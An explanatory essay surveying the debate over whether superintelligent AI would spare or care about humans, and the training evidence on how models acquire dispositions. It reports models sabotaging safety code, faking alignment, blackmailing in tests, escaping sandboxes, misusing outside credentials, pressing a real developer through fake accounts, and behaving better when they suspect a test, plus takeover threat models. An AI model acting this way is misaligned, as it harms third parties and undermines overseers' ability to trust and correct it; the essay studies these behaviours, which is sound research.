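In September 2024 Yudkowsky argued against the popular claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. His essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a Frenchman with a fortune of $170 billion. The sunlight that reaches Earth is the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of Arnault's fortune, and he won't give someone $77 just because he can afford to.

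Yudkowsky added a note saying that he was refuting only the argument from size. He wrote that if an AI wanted to keep people alive, the solar system wouldn't need to be large, because 800 gigawatts would power everyone's bodies and Earth gets far more than that. He and Christiano therefore agreed that sparing people would take few resources, but disagreed about whether an AI would want to.

Readers of the LessWrong copy, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), complained that the essay left out Christiano's argument. One pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, 1.3 million times $77. Others replied that Arnault chose the causes himself, and that giving money to you was not among them.

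Another reader proposed a different comparison. In it, you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault took it over and expanded it until it made $170 billion. You now ask him for a pension of $77 a year so that you don't starve. This comparison is fairer because people already have the sunlight and would only be asking to keep it. Most people would probably agree to pay the pension, but out of fairness or pity, and an AI might have neither.

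Another reply was that an AI could care a little about people but not enough to keep them alive. Suppose an AI would pay $1 to keep you alive. If it is taking Earth apart for materials, your air and food are no longer free, and keeping you alive may cost much more than $1. The earlier table applies to an AI that sets aside a fixed share of its resources for people. An AI that instead puts a low price on each life might spend nothing.

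That same month Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, reprinted much of the 2023 exchange and asked readers for the best arguments on each side, because he felt nobody had resolved it. One answer was that AIs would compete for resources, and those with even a slight concern for people would lose out to those with none. But so small a handicap would take a very long time to matter. If one AI reinvests everything and another reinvests all but a millionth, the second takes about 700,000 rounds to fall to half the size of the first. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, also pointed out that a kind AI could concentrate on gaining power first and be kind later. That would help people only if they survived until then, which is doubtful if the AIs wreck Earth in an early race.

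### Caring about something close to people

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in 2025, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* supposes for the sake of argument that an AI picks up millions of preferences from its surroundings. One of these is that free people get what they want, and the AI would spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on it.

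They still expected a bad result, because a mind's preferences affect each other. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve people would probably want to edit them too. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber all other animals.

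Christiano's argument works best if an AI has exactly the right preference but gives it very little weight. Yudkowsky and Soares thought an AI was more likely to have slightly wrong preferences. People might get 1% of the resources if 1% of an AI's preferences were exactly what they would choose. But they might get nothing if all its preferences were 99% right, because the AI could prefer something that only resembled people.

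They did accept that an AI could in principle aim at whatever people mean and want, without anyone listing every human value, but they thought this was far beyond current methods. This makes the target look somewhat larger, since an AI with that aim could learn the details from people. It would still need to care about the people who exist, not ones it had altered.

The book's readers disagreed about how much of this it had shown. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), accepted that a superintelligence with no particular wish for people to live happily would be fatal, but the reviewer was still unsure after finishing the book whether developers could shape what an AI wants. Arnold, in *The title is reasonable* (2025), thought the book's title was probably true, though he was less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes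 on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), expected a takeover by misaligned AIs to kill a large fraction of humanity but probably not everyone. He added that whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% shouldn't much change what people do now.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, another reply to the book, took up the comparison Christiano had made in 2022. Gradient descent is the usual method of adjusting a network's numbers during training. Breeding has made dogs much friendlier to people than wolves are, and many breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked. But the post also describes imaginary dogs that become superintelligent and replace humans with owners who love them and play with them more. Soares had raised the same possibility in 2023, when he said it was moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans.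 He didn't count building an improved copy of humanity as sparing humanity.

The post answers that breeders would have had plenty of time to correct the dogs' values as the dogs got smarter. AI developers also have more control than breeders, who must wait for a useful mutation. However, breeders never had to find out whether their dogs loved people themselves or preferred them only because no better owner was available, since no dog could make a better owner. Developers would need to test for that difference before an AI could act on it.

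## What training AI models has shown

Evidence from AI systems came to outweigh the comparison with people, even for the researchers who had proposed that comparison. The main reason is that engineers can train the same neural network twice and change one reward the second time, which nobody can do with a child. They can also alter a single number inside the trained network and observe the effect. Pope came to give more weight to machine-learning results, and Turner gave up theory to look for shards in networks. There had also been little evidence from AI systems when they began writing. "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment" appeared four months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

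### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

Turner's group started with a small network that steers a mouse through mazes on a screen. Other researchers had trained it to reach a piece of cheese, which they always put in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the empty top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to identify the network's goals and locate them inside it.

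If shard theory is right, the mouse should have more than one goal, and its surroundings should affect which one it pursues. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the researchers tried to predict the mouse's choice from three distances: the distance between the cheese and the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. Using the three distances raised this to 82.4%, which removes more than a third of the errors.

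The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it, although the mouse can't walk through walls. That would be odd in a planner simply seeking cheese. It makes more sense if nearby cheese triggers the pursuit, much as Pope and Turner thought a child drowning in front of you triggers your concern.

Mini and colleagues then looked at the middle of the network, where 128 channels each hold a 16-by-16 grid of values. In 11 of them, the high values followed the cheese around the maze. When the researchers replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of the 32,768 values often sent the mouse to a spot the researchers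 chose. This didn't work for every spot, and moving the cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

One reader asked whether those channels encoded the desire for cheese or only its location. If you tell a thirsty man that the well is to the north, he will walk north because his belief about where the water is has changed, even though he is no more or less thirsty. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't undermine the result about the three distances.

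The maze study supports the most modest part of shard theory, that ordinary training can give a network several goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues. It provides little evidence about the rest, because the mouse has no concept of anyone's welfare and never reflects on its goals. The study also repeats the problem in the toy calculation about children. The cheese and the corner always came together in training, so the mouse learned to pursue each to some degree, although its trainers intended it to pursue only the cheese.

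### Bad habits that spread

Language models are a better place to look for caring because they learn about people's needs from their training text. Most of the best evidence on how they acquire dispositions comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to have one bad habit and then checked the rest of its behaviour.

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described such an experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, further on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. In some it praised the idea of AIs enslaving humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no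 such answers.

Another copy of the model was trained on the same faulty code, but with the user requesting it for a computer security class. This copy hardly ever gave misaligned answers, so the code alone can't have caused the misalignment. The first copy seems to have learned more generally what sort of assistant would sabotage a stranger's program, and to have acted like that assistant elsewhere. OpenAI researchers found some support for this in June 2025. They identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest when the model processed quotes from morally dubious characters, and adjusting this pattern raised or lowered the misalignment. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to undo the misalignment.

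Training on 6,000 examples of bad code affected far more than coding, although on the simplest reading of shard theory it should mostly have produced bad coding. Misaligned answers were more common when the researchers asked for answers formatted like code, so resemblance to the training situation still had some effect.

Betley's model learned by copying examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported a similar spread in a model trained with rewards. Monte MacDiarmid, who had also worked on the maze study, published the paper in November 2025 with colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They started with a model that had read about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program quit early with a signal that it has passed its tests. They then rewarded the model for passing the tests in real training tasks that they knew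 it could cheat on.

In one experiment, a model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it got worse on every measure of misconduct the researchers tried, though they had never rewarded that misconduct. When it worked on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its answers involved private reasoning about how to appear aligned. Ordinary safety training with conversations then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working by itself on longer tasks.

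The researchers got better results by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated nearly every time, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Similarly, a boy who tackles his friends at rugby doesn't learn that he is a bully, because everyone has agreed to the tackling, but he might learn that from making the same tackle in a school corridor.

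This fits Pope and Turner's account of credit assignment rather well, since the same act had very different effects depending on how the model could interpret it. Developers, like parents, have to consider which behaviour they are rewarding, but they also have to consider what the model infers about itself from the reward.

If narrow training can make a model misbehave more broadly, a model trained to help in a few hundred situations might likewise act kindly in thousands of others. There is less evidence that kindness spreads this way, partly because most models in these experiments already behaved well and had little room to improve.

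### Training a character

Developers also try to train a whole character directly. In November 2025 Sharan Maiya and colleagues published *Open Character Training*, which describes giving three small, publicly available models eleven different characters, including a humorous one, a deeply caring one and a malevolent one. They trained each model on answers written in character, and then on text it wrote about its own character. The resulting characters were harder for users to break than characters set only by an instruction at the start of a conversation. The training hardly changed the models' general abilities.

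The deeply caring model shows that training can shape a model's general manner, not just its answers to particular questions. But the same method produced the malevolent model equally well, so the learning process did not itself favor kindness. Maiya and colleagues also measured how the models wrote and which traits they preferred to show. These are easier to produce than care itself, since someone on a helpline can sound deeply caring all day and still be glad to forget every caller after work.

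Other work teaches a model the reasons behind its principles. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic explains why it wants most of the behaviour described, and says it hopes Claude will care about the people it talks to. *Teaching Claude why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, reports a test of whether reasons help, using invented situations in which a model could get its way through misconduct such as blackmailing an engineer. Training a model on good behaviour in very similar situations reduced its misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers were rewritten so that the model also thought through its values, misconduct fell to 3%.

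Training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice produced about the same improvement. This result is more encouraging because the conversations looked so little like the test. Advising other people would not obviously instill a habit of refusing blackmail, but it might instill a general concern about right and wrong.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AIs for deception, had reported a similar success in September 2025. They trained models to reason about a set of principles against acting covertly. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained models also remarked more often that they might be in a test, and when the researchers weakened that belief, covert actions became more common again.

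### Behaving well under suspicion

In the summer of 2026, models did harm outside the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had access to the real internet, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

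Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems. The company's evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own poor security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that cared about the developer would have had a reason to leave him alone whatever the rules of the exercise were, but only if it believed that he existed.

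*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. The newer model, Mythos 5.2, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic gives a model a routine task that something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but seldom misused what they found. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), gives the rates of misuse without reasonable authorisation as 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models. Anthropic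 thought that training on respecting boundaries had probably helped, but it wasn't sure what else had.

The newer models may also behave better because they are better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. In 96% of AISI's runs with a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

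Two models might both leave other people's files alone, one because it cares what happens to the people and the other only when it thinks somebody is checking. If each took 100 tests and the second model suspected a test in 96 of them, it would misbehave in at most four, a failure rate about as low as Mythos 5.2's 3.1%. This example doesn't estimate what Mythos 5.2 is like, because the 96% and 3.1% figures come from different tests, and a model that wonders whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't. Running 10,000 tests wouldn't separate the two models much better if nearly all the tests looked like tests.

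People face a milder version of this problem with each other. A new babysitter behaves well while the parents are in the room, but over the years they will hear from the children, come home early, and see what she does when behaving well requires a sacrifice. She also usually can't tell when she is being tested.

Some evidence suggests that awareness of tests changes behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested the more widely available version of Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model and stricter safeguards. In a task that tempted it to cheat, it cheated in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The newer model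 may also have cheated less because it took the added line as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, rather than because it thought it was being tested.

Anthropic can check more directly by reading the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying almost nothing about how the awareness changed those choices. Claude's constitution calls for it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so the most useful figure would be how much its behavior differs between the two cases. The difference would be close to zero for a model that cared about people, but also for one with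 a fixed habit of following rules, so this measurement could rule out that the model was performing for the test but couldn't establish that it cared.

### A child and a language model

A child is born with some rewards already in place and learns over several years what other people are and what they need. Stories and arguments about kindness come later. A language model develops in almost the reverse order. It first learns to predict human writing, which gives it the ideas of pain, comfort and betrayal, and developers start rewarding it only afterwards.

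Children and AI models also get their rewards from different sources. A toddler can enjoy her brother's smile without anyone having to judge her conduct correctly. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgements enter every stage of a model's alignment training, from choosing the data to checking the results. The people making these judgements have biases and limited attention, disagree about values, and can't always tell whether an expert answer is right. A rater who prefers a pleasant answer to a true one rewards the model for the wrong behaviour.

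People also learn values from language, which makes the contrast less sharp. One commenter on shard theory argued that people learn most of their values this way, from ideas that their society has built up over centuries, with inborn drives to anchor them. He wanted developers to work from the same ideas, using a model's knowledge of human morality to judge its plans. Training that teaches a model the reasons behind its principles is close to this proposal. It is much less clear whether the ideas need something like inborn drives to anchor them.

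Language models give the most support to one step of the 2022 argument, Pope's point that a mind can't learn to value what it has no concept of. A language model already has a concept of human welfare when its character training begins. Its developers also don't face Turner's problem of finding "my family" in a brain, because they can describe what they want in words. The experiments on cheating and on reasons add some support for the view that reward or example can shape a broad disposition.

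The step from simple rewards to caring remains almost untested. Nobody has trained a capable language model from a smile detector and a few other crude signals. Any kindness the models show may have come from imitating billions of people, most of whom were born with social drives, so it can't settle whether those drives are necessary. Byrnes could accept every result on character training without changing his mind about the brain. The small experiments on self-other overlap and on agents that share a partner's hunger test the question more directly, but in them the connection between self and other was built in by hand.

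How reflection and power affect a model's values is also largely untested. Models can explain their principles well, but they have not examined them over many rounds and rewritten their successors' principles. Nobody has seen how a model behaves when it no longer needs people's approval.

### The gloomier reading

Pessimists can accept nearly all of these numbers. Yudkowsky has compared a language model to an actress, who can learn to play a drunk convincingly without drinking. On this view, a model that has learned to write like a caring person has shown that it can play the part, but not that it cares. The same training easily produces both caring and malevolent characters, which fits his comparison well. That result would also fit a mind that really takes on the character it is trained to have, and no experiment has yet shown which explanation is correct.

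Others draw their conclusion from how unexpected the results were. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked researchers to rate how surprising a range of possible results would be, without saying which were real, and the researchers found the real ones highly surprising. A commenter on a 2026 post about the evolution argument expressed the general worry without mentioning biology, saying that you can't tell from a good score in training what a system will do in a new situation.

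Byrnes worries more about future systems that learn mostly from reward than about today's language models. One sceptic similarly predicted that newer algorithms trained on the mouse's task would look more like pure pursuers of reward and less like bundles of shards. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives Byrnes's worry some support. MacDiarmid's model turned bad while earning rewards for passing tests, and Mythos 5 did its harm while trying to finish an assigned task.

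However, developers have repeatedly found a fault and reduced it within months, as the fall in misuse from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 shows. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training has no influence on how a model behaves. But the same pattern would appear if each new model were partly learning which situations its developers check. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved" and warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Developers could make some progress on telling these explanations apart by reporting how each model behaves when its internal activity shows no sign that it suspects a test, even if that leaves only a handful of runs.
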